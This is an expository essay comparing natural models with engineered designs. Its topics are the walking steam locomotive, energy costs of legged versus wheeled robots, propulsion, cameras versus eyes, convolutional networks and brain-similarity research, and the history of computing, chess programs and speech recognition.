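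Scholtz also suggests that people got the idea of the wheel from dung beetles. Middle Eastern farmers began to domesticate cattle around 8000 BC, which would have brought more dung and more beetles close to people's homes. If he is right, the wheel, the standard example of an invention without a natural model, did have one. But his evidence is circumstantial. The earliest signs of scarab worship in Egypt date from before 3000 BC, so they may not predate the first wheels. A ball of dung also differs from a wheel in having no axle.

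### The steam engine that walked

In 1813 William Brunton, an engineer at the Butterley Company in Derbyshire, patented a locomotive with legs. The company had to move limestone about a mile and a quarter from a quarry to a canal, on a slope of 1 in 50. Few people believed that smooth iron wheels would grip smooth iron rails well enough to pull a load. Other engineers hauled wagons with cables or used a toothed wheel on a toothed rail.

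Brunton's engine, the Steam Horse, weighed two and a quarter tons and rode on four unpowered wheels. Two mechanical legs at the back pushed against the ground and moved it at about three miles per hour. It seems to have worked, and a larger version hauled loads up a slope of 1 in 36 at a colliery in County Durham until its boiler exploded during a demonstration in July 1815, killing thirteen spectators. The boiler exploded because someone had screwed the safety valves down too tightly, not because of the legs.

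By then other engineers had shown that the legs were unnecessary. In 1813 William Hedley, the manager of Wylam Colliery near Newcastle, demonstrated that smooth wheels could grip the rails. His locomotive Puffing Billy weighed more than eight tons, reached five miles per hour and stayed in use until 1862.

A rough calculation shows how little grip a locomotive needs. On a slope of 1 in 50, gravity pulls a train backwards with a force equal to a fiftieth of its weight. If the driving wheels can push with a force equal to a tenth of the engine's weight before they slip, the engine can hold itself and wagons weighing four times as much. Friction reduces the load it can haul up the slope.

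Brunton let wheels carry the weight and added legs because he underestimated the friction between wheels and rails, not out of respect for nature. An experiment corrected this mistake, much as the Wrights used a wind tunnel to correct Lilienthal's table. But the wheels succeeded on iron rails that people had laid for them.

### Cost of transport

Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

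cost of transport = P / (mgv)

Here P is power, m is mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and v is speed. The result has no units. A value of 1 means that moving something one metre horizontally takes as much energy as lifting it one metre.

For example, a 70-kilogram person walking at one metre per second uses about 231 watts of food energy, so

231 / (70 × 9.8 × 1) ≈ 0.34

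According to S. S. Wilson's 1973 article on bicycles in Scientific American, walking takes about 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre, and cycling takes about a fifth of that. The walking figure converts to a cost of transport of 0.32. At commuting speeds a cyclist uses more energy, perhaps 77 kilojoules per kilometre, or 0.11 for a 70-kilogram rider, which is still only about a third of the figure for walking.

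Legged robots do worse than people. In *LEVA*, Arnold, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) compared their own robot, an ETH Zurich machine with a wheel at the end of each of its four legs, with several other load-carrying robots. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a 1.3-metre-tall humanoid robot that can walk or roll. The table combines both papers' figures with Wilson's and adds a typical petrol car.

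| Traveller | Cost of transport | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.06 | Scientific American |
| Wheeled warehouse robot (C-Matic 06) | 0.08 | Arnold and colleagues |
| Robot with wheels on its legs (LEVA), rolling | 0.15 to 0.23 | Arnold and colleagues |
| Car of 1,500 kg with driver, using 8 litres per 100 km | 0.17 | Calculated at 32 megajoules per litre |
| Person walking | 0.32 | Scientific American |
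| Four-legged robot (Barry, 2022) | 0.7 | Arnold and colleagues |
| Humanoid robot (X2-N), walking | 1.0 to 1.7 | Ning and colleagues |
| Four-legged hydraulic robot (BigDog, 2008) | 15 | Arnold and colleagues |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Those for people and the car are based on the energy in food and fuel, but those for the electric robots leave out the energy lost in generating their electricity. The car looks efficient partly because the formula includes the car's own weight in the load. If only the driver counts as the load, its figure rises from 0.17 to about 3.7.

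Tests that compare feet and wheels on the same robot avoid most of these problems. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WaveForward*, fitted a four-legged robot with casters, on which it moves by twisting its legs. In the best case, its cost of transport was 89.1 percent lower on casters than on foot. In simulation, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) found that skating halved a humanoid's cost of transport at one metre per second, counting only the work done by its joints. But the robot turned poorly on skates, and walking was more efficient below about half a metre per second.

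X2-N used more energy walking than rolling, but the size of the difference depends on its speed and on whether the power it draws standing still is counted. When its operators set a speed of one metre per second, its electrical cost of transport was 1.65 on feet and 0.32 on wheels, a fivefold difference. But the power and energy readings imply that it walked at only about 0.34 metres per second, so the 74 watts it draws standing still added more to the energy used per metre. At similar real speeds, a little over 0.4 metres per second, the figures were about 1.0 and 0.67. Without the standing power, walking took roughly three times as much energy per metre as rolling.

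The robots' legs are also less efficient than legs can be, since a person walking uses about a third as much energy, for the same weight and distance, as X2-N does walking at its most efficient. The bicycle gives the fairest comparison of wheels and legs because the same muscles power walking and cycling. On a good road, cycling takes a third to a fifth as much energy as walking the same distance.

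### Propellers and fish tails

Ships and fish both move forward by pushing water backwards. The usual measure here is propulsive efficiency, the share of the power delivered to the propeller or tail that goes into pushing the body forward:

efficiency = thrust × speed / power delivered

LaBarbera's analysis gives about 60 percent for ship propellers and 96 to 98 percent for a flexible fin that swings from side to side, like a fish's tail. Even a perfect device loses some energy to the moving water it leaves behind. If a vessel travels at speed v and pushes water out behind it at speed u, measured from the vessel, the efficiency cannot exceed

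2 / (1 + u/v)

An efficiency of 97 percent therefore requires water to leave only about 6 percent faster than it arrived. This means pushing a lot of water gently, which a broad tail can do because it sweeps through a large area. A propeller also wastes energy by making the water spin.

Vogel nevertheless sees no reason to regard ship propellers as less effective than fish tails. Both views can be right, because propulsive efficiency doesn't measure what happens before power reaches the water. A ship's engine turns a shaft, which can drive a propeller directly. A tail the size of a ship's rudder would have to stop and reverse at every stroke, so it would face the same scaling problem that made large flapping wings impractical.

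Copying a fish does not guarantee efficiency either. *Biomimetic Soft Underwater Robot Inspired by the Red Muscle and Tendon Structure* measured costs of transport from 0.08 to 1.00 for the same robot mackerel, depending on the rhythm and timing of its movements. The lowest matches the wheeled warehouse robot's, even though water supports a fish's weight and slow swimming meets little drag. A later Scientific American chart likewise shows a person on a bicycle in line with the trend for swimming animals.

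### Robots built like animals and people

Legged and humanoid robots attract interest today even though wheels are much more efficient, partly because efficient travel is not these robots' main purpose. Legs can climb stairs, and arms can handle objects designed for human hands.

In commercial transport, wheels were still well ahead in 2025. Arnold and colleagues wrote that legged robots for heavy loads were still at the research stage, while wheeled robots already carried goods around warehouses. They added that robots able to pick up their own loads, such as Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit, typically give up compactness, efficiency or speed. Researchers in Hong Kong and the Shanghai company Agibot developed X2-N, a robot that has climbed stairs and carried packages in tests. Its energy trials took place in a laboratory, with an overhead crane for safety.

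These robots copy bodies more closely than they copy muscles. X2-N uses electric motors and gears. Its legs have the usual humanoid joints, except that the joint that turns the leg is at the foot instead of the hip. Each foot is a wheel lying on its side. To start rolling, the robot twists its ankles until the wheels stand upright, which takes about two seconds. No animal could grow such a foot, for the same reasons that no animal could grow any other kind of wheel.

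Ning and colleagues trained X2-N to walk in a simulator, using reinforcement learning instead of writing rules for its gait. In this method, a program tries out movements, receives a numerical score and adjusts a neural network to raise the score. At first the score rewarded joint movements that matched recordings of people walking. The researchers later dropped that reward and added stairs, slopes and rough ground, but the robot kept its humanlike gait. The trained network sets targets for the joints 50 times a second, and simpler controllers adjust the motors 1,000 times a second. A separate controller based on equations of motion handles the arms.

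Zhao's and Arnold's teams also trained their robots in simulation, where a fall can't damage them. But simulators leave out some features of the real world. At a set speed of one metre per second, X2-N's joints did more than twice as much work per metre when walking on a real floor as in the simulator.

The main argument for giving robots a human shape is that people have already built their surroundings to suit human bodies. Ning and colleagues say humanoid bodies work well in "human-oriented environments". If a robot can use existing stairs, doors and tools, its owner doesn't have to replace them. The human shape also lets engineers train robots on recordings of human movement, as they did with X2-N.

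The robot LEVA suggests that this argument has limits. It fits into human buildings without a head, hands or upright posture. Its designers made it narrow enough for doors and corridors that meet German building standards and trained it to climb stairs, though it rolls wherever the floor is suitable. To carry a standard 60-by-40-centimetre box, it lowers itself over the box, hooks on and holds it beneath its body.

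Engineers have a good reason to copy a body plan when the environment was built around that body and would be expensive to change, but they need to copy only the features the environment requires. Where people could afford to rebuild the environment, they laid roads and rails and used wheels. AI systems also work in surroundings made for people, including written language, software and documents. This gives developers a reason to match what people can read and do, but not to copy the neurons that make it possible.

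## Vision: cameras, image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Engineers building object-recognition machines borrowed ideas directly from neurons, which makers of aircraft and vehicles had no reason to do. Designers of the cameras that supply the images borrowed much less from biology.

### Cameras and eyes

A camera and a human eye form images in the same way. Light spreads out from each point in a scene, and a lens bends it back to a point on a light-sensitive surface. One equation covers both:

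1/f = 1/a + 1/b

Here f is the focal length of the lens, a is the distance from the lens to the object, and b is the distance from the lens to the sharp image. As an object comes closer, either b or f has to change. A camera with a 50-millimetre lens changes b, moving the lens about 2.6 millimetres outward to focus on something a metre away. The human eye changes f. Its muscles reshape the lens, shortening the focal length from about 17 millimetres for a distant hill to about 16 for a book at 25 centimetres. Fish focus by moving the lens, as a camera does.

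The camera did not come from studying the eye. People had long known that a small hole in the wall of a dark room projects the scene outside onto the opposite wall, and by the mid-sixteenth century they were fitting lenses to the hole. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler compared the eye to such a room when he explained that it forms an upside-down image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The camera helped people understand the eye, as in Hayes and Ford's account of the gull's wing.

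Eyes and cameras differ much more in how they record the image. A digital camera has a uniform grid of pixels and usually reads all of them at fixed intervals, perhaps 30 times a second, whether or not anything has changed. The human retina has about 5 million cones, the cells used for colour and fine detail. They are densest at its centre, where there are up to about 200,000 per square millimetre. Covering the whole retina at that density would take about 200 million cones. Sharp vision therefore covers an area only about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, and the eyes jump about three times a second to point it at something new.

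The retina also discards much of what it detects. It has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Cells in between compare neighbouring points and successive moments, so the nerve mostly carries differences in light. If experimenters hold an image perfectly still on the retina, it fades from view within seconds.

These designs suit different jobs. A camera has to record the whole picture well because the photographer cannot know which part someone will later want to examine, whereas an animal can look again at a part of the scene it needs to see better.

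The event camera deliberately copies the retina's response to change. It descends from the silicon retina, a chip that Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built at the California Institute of Technology around 1990. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when

|log I − log I₀| > θ

where I is the current brightness, I₀ is the brightness at the pixel's last signal, and θ is a fixed threshold. The logarithm makes the pixel respond to proportional changes, so a 20 percent increase counts equally in sunlight and in a dim room. Event cameras can time changes to within microseconds and produce little data when nothing moves. In 2021 Sony and the French company Prophesee brought out event sensors for industrial equipment. Engineers use event cameras to monitor fast machinery and count small parts, and researchers have used them to guide drones. They remain a specialist product, partly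 because screens and most recognition software work with full frames. They also copy only part of the eye, since they normally keep the uniform grid.

### From cat neurons to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, at Johns Hopkins University, recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats while showing them patterns on a screen. Many of the neurons responded to a bar or edge at one particular angle. Some of these, which Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, responded only when the edge was in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at the same angle anywhere within a small area. They proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

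Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this proposal into an artificial neural network. His neocognitron, published in 1980, had layers of "S-cells" that detected features and layers of "C-cells" that still responded when a feature moved slightly. He repeated the pair several times so later layers could combine edges into corners and corners into whole characters. The network learned to distinguish handwritten digits from unlabelled examples.

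Fukushima also made a change that biology does not allow. All the S-cells looking for a given feature used the same weights, wherever in the picture they were. This is the main idea behind the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, layer after layer. For one filter, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = f( Σ w(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q) + c )

where x is the brightness of each pixel, w holds the filter's weights, the sum runs over a small patch, c is a constant, and f is the same kind of simple function that other artificial neurons use.

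Sharing weights greatly reduces how many the network has to learn. Suppose a picture has 200 by 200 pixels and the first layer has one unit for each pixel. If every unit receives input from every pixel, the layer needs 1.6 billion weights. If each unit receives input from only a 5-by-5 patch, it needs a million. If all the units also share one filter, it needs 25. A brain can't share weights this way because every neuron has its own synapses, but it gets a similar result by having similar edge detectors for every part of the visual field.

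In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US mail. They kept the layout that Fukushima had taken from the cortex but replaced his learning rule with backpropagation, which was less like biology and worked better. By the late 1990s banks were using such networks to read cheques.

Convolutional networks took over the rest of image recognition after 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had five guesses to place each picture in one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet failed on 15.3 percent of the pictures, and the runner-up on 26.2 percent. AlexNet's layout was an old idea, but researchers now had more labelled photographs and more powerful graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

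AlexNet also resembled the cortex in a way nobody had designed. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that training gave its early layers filters that detect stripes at particular angles, much like many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. The developers had specified small filters but not what they should detect.

This history counts against the weak claim that copying organisms is rarely the quickest approach. The first networks to recognize everyday objects well used a layout that came from a cat's brain. But the layout didn't work on ordinary photographs until enough data and computing power became available, more than thirty years after the neocognitron.

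### Vision transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google showed that image recognition can work without much of the layout borrowed from the visual cortex. They used a transformer, a network design from language processing that weighs how each element of the input relates to every other element. Their vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats them somewhat like the words in a sentence. Its first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the picture, which a convolutional network can usually do only after many layers.

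But a transformer has to learn from examples what a convolutional network has built in, such as the fact that neighbouring patches tend to belong together. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Google team's transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With up to 300 million pictures, the transformers matched or beat them. Kokotajlo similarly argued that enough engine power can make up for a cruder design.

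| System | What it kept from the visual cortex | What its designers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron (1980) | Local feature detectors, tolerance of small shifts, repeated stages | Units in different places share weights |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation (1989) | The neocognitron's general layout | Labelled examples and backpropagation replace Fukushima's learning rule |
| Vision transformer (2020) | Simple units in successive layers | Every patch can affect every other from the first layer |

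### How researchers compute brain similarity scores

The table compares designs, but a network's internal activity may resemble a brain's even if its layout does not. To compute a brain similarity score, researchers show the same pictures to an animal or person and to a network, then compare the brain's responses with the output of the network's units.

The most common method is regression. Researchers take the outputs z of one layer of the network and look for weights W and constants b that predict the brain's responses:

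predicted response = Wz + b

Researchers fit W and b on some of the pictures and test the predictions on others. A layer can have many more units than there are pictures, so the fitting has to limit how freely it uses them, for example by penalizing large weights. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. Researchers usually then correct it for noise, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, and even a perfect model could not predict those variations. If the raw correlation is 0.45 and noise limits it to at most 0.9, the corrected score is 0.5.

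A second family of methods compares the overall pattern of responses. Researchers calculate how similar the brain's responses are for every pair of pictures, then do the same for the network. If two dogs produce similar brain activity and a dog and a chair do not, the network should show the same pattern. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), puts these similarities in a table K for the network and a table L for the brain and calculates

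CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) × H(L, L) )

where H measures how strongly two tables vary together. Identical patterns score 1.

These methods can give different answers because regression doesn't have to use the whole network. Suppose that 50 of a layer's 1,000 units match the recorded neurons and the other 950 respond to something else. Regression can give the 950 very little weight and still predict the neurons well. CKA normally counts all 1,000, so the extra units lower the score. Extra units also matter when researchers use neurons to predict the network's units. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes earlier work which found that these predictions are much less accurate than predictions of neurons from networks. This suggests that networks contain much that the recorded neurons lack.

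### Do better networks become more brain-like?

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects. They had not trained the networks to resemble a brain. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons' activity better than one trained directly on recordings of that activity.

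The networks also matched the visual cortex in their order of processing. According to Yamins and Nayebi, early layers generally best match early visual areas, and later layers later ones. If the trend had continued, progress in AI would have produced steadily better models of the brain without anyone trying to build them.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they predicted the responses of inferotemporal neurons better only until they reached about 70 percent accuracy. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that level, prediction scores fell as accuracy rose. The scores come from Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, including the monkey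 recordings that Yamins's team had used.

The researchers then tested several hundred networks from a public library on other recordings from monkeys. About 30 percent of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for phones.

Linsley and colleagues think newer networks have found ways of recognizing objects that people do not use. In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the parts of a picture they found most useful for recognizing the object. The researchers compared maps of these choices with maps of the pixels that most affected a network's decision. The best match, a network trained to resist misleading changes to its input, captured about half of the variation in the players' maps. More accurate networks matched the players' maps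 less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence that improvement stopped. The trend lines follow the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy, and any such line must fall after its peak unless the most accurate network is also the best predictor. The comparison between EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 doesn't have this problem, but it shows no improvement rather than a decline.

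*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, finding that similarity to the brain rose with performance in both vision networks and language models. It compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision networks received the same photographs, and the language models received written captions. The correlation between similarity and performance was 0.53 for vision networks, using accuracy on ImageNet, and 0.89 for language models, using a combined score from tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

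With a correlation of 0.53, accuracy accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in similarity across vision networks. The language result is stronger but rests on far fewer models, some of them closely related, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a retrained version of it. The people in the scanner were also looking at pictures, so the result is about how models represent the content of a scene and provides little evidence about how people process language.

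Shen and colleagues also tracked networks during training. Vision networks reached about 85 percent of their final similarity to the brain after a fifth of their training, while accuracy rose more gradually. The researchers suggest that networks may have to develop brain-like activity before they can perform well. However, any measure that levels off early will appear to lead one that levels off late, even if neither affects the other.

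### Why the studies disagree

One difference is what the researchers recorded. Electrodes in a monkey's brain pick up the activity of single neurons or small groups. A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement in the scans that Shen and colleagues used covered a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres across, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A network could match the average activity of a region without matching its individual neurons.

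The measures also differ. Linsley and colleagues fitted a regression from each network to the neurons. Shen and colleagues used CKA, which involves no fitting, and averaged the scores of the best-matching 5 percent of brain regions, so a network could do well without matching most of the brain. The choice of measure can change the result. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared several networks with the same monkey recordings and found that different measures ranked the networks differently.

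The two studies also tested different sets of networks, though this probably explains less. Brain-Score accepts networks from anyone, but the other vision networks in both studies came from the same public library, timm. Few timm networks score below 70 percent on ImageNet, so weak networks are probably not the main source of the positive trend that Shen and colleagues found.

The most useful test so far is *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), which compared more than 600 networks with eight datasets, including monkey recordings, human brain scans and measurements from outside the skull. Similarity to the brain data increased with the amount of training and then levelled off on all eight. CKA and a related measure that compares patterns across pictures showed the same general trend, though it was less pronounced without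 any fitting.

More accurate networks also scored higher in every brain region examined. In the monkey recordings that Brain-Score uses, networks' accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with their similarity to inferotemporal neurons. Since monkey recordings and regression can produce a strong positive trend, neither can fully explain the negative trend that Linsley and colleagues found.

The range of accuracy matters more. Some networks in Gokce and colleagues' study were trained on only a few hundred pictures and recognized images poorly, which makes a positive trend easier to find. Among networks with at least 40 percent accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on another image collection, although similarity rose less steeply. The researchers did not separately test networks above 70 percent accuracy, where the disputed reversal begins.

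Their curves could not have shown a reversal either. They fitted the equation

S = E − A(X + k)^(−α)

where S is similarity, X is the amount of training, and E, A, k and α are constants. With A and α positive, the second term shrinks as X grows, so S can only rise towards its ceiling, E. But they also checked the curves against twelve larger networks, some trained on about two billion pictures, and these followed the same flattening trend.

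The results are easiest to reconcile if networks quickly become more similar to the visual cortex while they are still poor at recognizing images, and the similarity then largely levels off. After that, whether the trend is slightly up or slightly down could depend on the choice of recordings and measure. The plateau has good support from several kinds of data. Networks may really get worse at predicting inferotemporal neurons, but there is less evidence for this.

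### Why different designs become alike

Gokce and colleagues also found that a network's design has less effect on its similarity to the brain as training increases. With few training pictures, CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the visual cortex, had high similarity scores, while vision transformers had low ones. With more pictures the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. A brain-like layout therefore seems to help most when data is scarce, and networks can become about equally brain-like without one.

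One explanation is that brains and networks face the same problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) notes that developers train networks on tasks that evolution shaped human vision to perform, such as separating objects from their surroundings. Shen and colleagues compare this with the camera-like eyes that evolved independently in vertebrates and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

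Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical version of the argument. The harder a task is, they reason, the fewer ways a network without spare units can do it, so any two such networks are likely to be similar. One of their theorems applies to two networks that can each do the task and whose activity matches, after a linear conversion, in two successive layers. It says that

share of units with an exact counterpart ≥ m / d

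where m is the smallest number of units with which the first of those layers could do its part of the task, and d is the number it actually has. Units count as counterparts if their outputs match after rescaling.

They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable". But the theorem gives a strong guarantee only for networks close to the minimum size. If a task needs 1,000 units and the layer has 1,000, every unit must have a counterpart. If the layer has 100,000, the theorem guarantees a match for only 1 percent of them. Developers often build networks much larger than the task requires, so many of the units could represent features that brains do not have.

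### What a high score can hide

On some widely used recordings, the scores are close to the highest researchers could expect. Feather and colleagues report that the best models predict inferotemporal neurons about 90 percent as well as one monkey's neurons predict another's. That could mean the networks are very brain-like or the test is too easy.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found evidence that regression is too easy a test of whether a network resembles the brain. They compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. Networks with very different designs and training scored almost the same for many brain regions. With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. They did not reach that level on a measure that compares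 patterns of activity without fitting.

The researchers then added a stricter test. In a human brain, each visual region's activity resembles that of some other regions more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A network layer used as a model of one region should therefore show the same pattern of similarity to the other regions. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, including some that had tied on the ordinary score.

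A regression score, which measures how well brain activity can be predicted from a network, sometimes cannot show whether training made the network more brain-like. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained networks and networks with random weights can predict human brain activity about equally well while capturing different parts of it. A high score is good evidence that a network contains information useful for predicting a brain, but much weaker evidence that it processes images the way the brain does.

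### Training networks on human feature maps

If ordinary training no longer makes networks more brain-like, developers can aim for similarity directly. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, did this with the ClickMe maps, which covered about 200,000 ImageNet pictures. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a second error to the usual one:

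total error = classification error + λ × (difference between the human map and the network's map)

The constant λ sets how much the human maps matter. For each picture with a human map, the training program works out which pixels most affect the network's decision and compares the resulting map with the human one at several levels of blur. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce both the difference between the maps and the classification error. For pictures without a human map, only the classification error counts.

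The researchers trained six networks this way, including convolutional networks and designs that use parts of transformers. They tested these and 135 ordinary networks on recordings from 95 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. All the ordinary networks faced a trade-off between accuracy and predicting the neurons' activity. The six harmonized networks predicted that activity significantly better than the best ordinary network, and Linsley and colleagues report that the method does not reduce object-recognition accuracy. In their 2025 paper, they add that harmonized networks also respond more like people to images altered to fool the networks.

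This suggests the mismatch with the brain comes more from what networks learn than from how they are built. But each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the researchers had placed the electrodes in areas that respond strongly to faces.

Training on brain recordings instead of human choices has had a smaller effect. Gokce and colleagues took a vision transformer that had already learned to classify pictures and trained it further on both pictures and brain data. Its average similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. Four other networks showed the same pattern. The gains usually carried over to recordings not used in training, so the networks had learned something general about brains. But a developer who only wants accurate image recognition would have no reason to train a network this way.

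## Computing: from models of neurons to today's AI systems

Computing is the closest precedent for the debate about AI and brains because its engineers wanted machines to do mental work, and some started from a model of the neuron.

### Logical neurons and the stored-program computer

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a model that treats a neuron as a switch. In modern notation, each input x is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if

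w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and 0 otherwise, where the w's are weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 1. With a threshold of 2 it switches on only if both inputs are on (AND), and with a threshold of 1 it switches on if either is (OR). One input with a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 gives NOT. These units are enough for arithmetic. When a machine adds two binary digits, it carries a 1 if both digits are 1, and it writes a 1 if either digit is 1 but not both.

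John von Neumann used the McCulloch–Pitts model of neurons in his 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", an early description of a computer that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. He described the circuits as idealized neurons and compared the input and output equipment to sensory and motor nerves. The historian Tara Abraham notes that other scholars have called the McCulloch–Pitts paper integral to the design of digital computers.

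Zador and colleagues go further and say that early efforts to build an "artificial brain" led to von Neumann's design, which probably overstates the brain's influence. In 1937 Claude Shannon had already shown, without mentioning neurons, that electrical switches could carry out logic. Early computer builds relied less on von Neumann's draft than on lectures and reports from the following year. Von Neumann used the model neuron as a convenient way to describe logic without choosing the hardware.

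The machine itself had little in common with a brain. Its memory was separate from the circuits that did arithmetic, whereas a brain stores what it learns in the synapses that carry its signals. The machine carried out one instruction at a time, in step with a clock, while neurons work at the same time without a common clock. One wrong digit could ruin the machine's result, but a brain keeps working even though its synapses often fail.

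Von Neumann later stressed these differences himself. According to *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), he regarded the nervous system as a universal computing machine with a fundamentally different architecture, because neurons are too slow to work the way his computer did. Even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second. Between one jump of the eyes and the next, a neuron has time for only about 30 spikes, and a computer could not recognize a face in 30 sequential steps.

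In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to calling the brain a computer. He argues that McCulloch–Pitts networks can carry out any logical function only because someone outside the network chooses the weights, and nobody sets a brain's synapses that way. A pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly. This objection does not apply to artificial neural networks, because a training program does set their weights.

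### Chess: human selection against mass search

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35ᵈ positions. In 1950, Shannon described two ways to keep the search manageable. A program could examine every move to a limited depth, or it could follow only the promising moves, as people do.

Many early chess programmers tried to make their programs consider only a few promising moves, as people do. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent much of the 1970s on a program meant to reason like a master, but it never played competently. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University switched their program to examining every move in 1973, partly because selective programs kept discarding good ones. Their program dominated computer chess for the rest of the decade.

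IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. At that rate, it could examine 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes, enough to look about seven moves ahead. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning can nearly double that depth. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move.

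The computer scientist Rich Sutton recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed by the success of Deep Blue's search-based approach and complained that people didn't play that way. But Deep Blue also used human knowledge, since grandmasters helped IBM's engineers adjust the rules it used to judge positions.

Twenty years later AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess without any human games. Its neural network took in a position, gave each possible move a probability, and estimated who would win. A search program used both outputs to choose moves while AlphaZero played against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs,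 while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero was more like a human player than Deep Blue because it used learned judgement to decide which moves to examine. Botvinnik had wanted a program that was similarly selective but could not write down the rules for it. In 2020, Stockfish's developers kept its mass search but added a small neural network to judge positions.

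### Speech recognition: rules against statistics

Speech recognition engineers used the aviation argument explicitly. IBM's *Speech recognition*, a company history, describes Shoebox, a 1961 machine that recognized 16 spoken words using 31 transistors. Its inventor, William Dersch, ignored features that people listen for, such as pitch, because he thought using them would be "like designing an airplane by copying a bird's feathers". In 1987 Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's later speech group, said that machines move on wheels and fly without flapping, and that his group had looked for "the natural way for the machine to do it".

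From 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA paid several teams to build systems that could understand spoken sentences. Most relied on templates and hand-written rules, with advice from linguists. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, says the best system was Dragon, which used statistics instead. But the system that met ARPA's accuracy target was Harpy, which combined Dragon's approach with hand-written knowledge of speech, so the early contest between statistics and hand-written knowledge was closer than it is usually described.

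Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that arrives over a noisy line. Given a sound recording A, the program looks for the string of words W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "I scream" and "ice cream" can sound nearly identical, so the choice between them depends on the second term.

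For the first term, IBM converted the sound into one of 200 symbols every hundredth of a second. It modelled each word with a hidden Markov model, which steps through a series of unseen states and produces symbols with certain probabilities. For the second term, the group counted sequences of three words in a collection of IBM correspondence. Many reasonable sequences never appeared there, and a probability of zero would have guaranteed an error whenever someone spoke one. The group therefore blended three frequencies:

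P(next word) = λ₃ f(next | last two words) + λ₂ f(next | last word) + λ₁ f(next)

where each f is a frequency in the collection and the λ's are constants. The resulting system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to train it on their own voices and pause between words.

The linguists IBM had assigned to the group went back to their old department. One of them had promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did. Jelinek's group still felt sure that grammar would improve its predictions, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of sentences with their structure marked by hand, so that a program could learn grammar statistically. Using parts of speech to predict words did not help. Hermansky found that speech engineers also kept several techniques that mimic human hearing.

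### Sutton's lesson and the neural network objection

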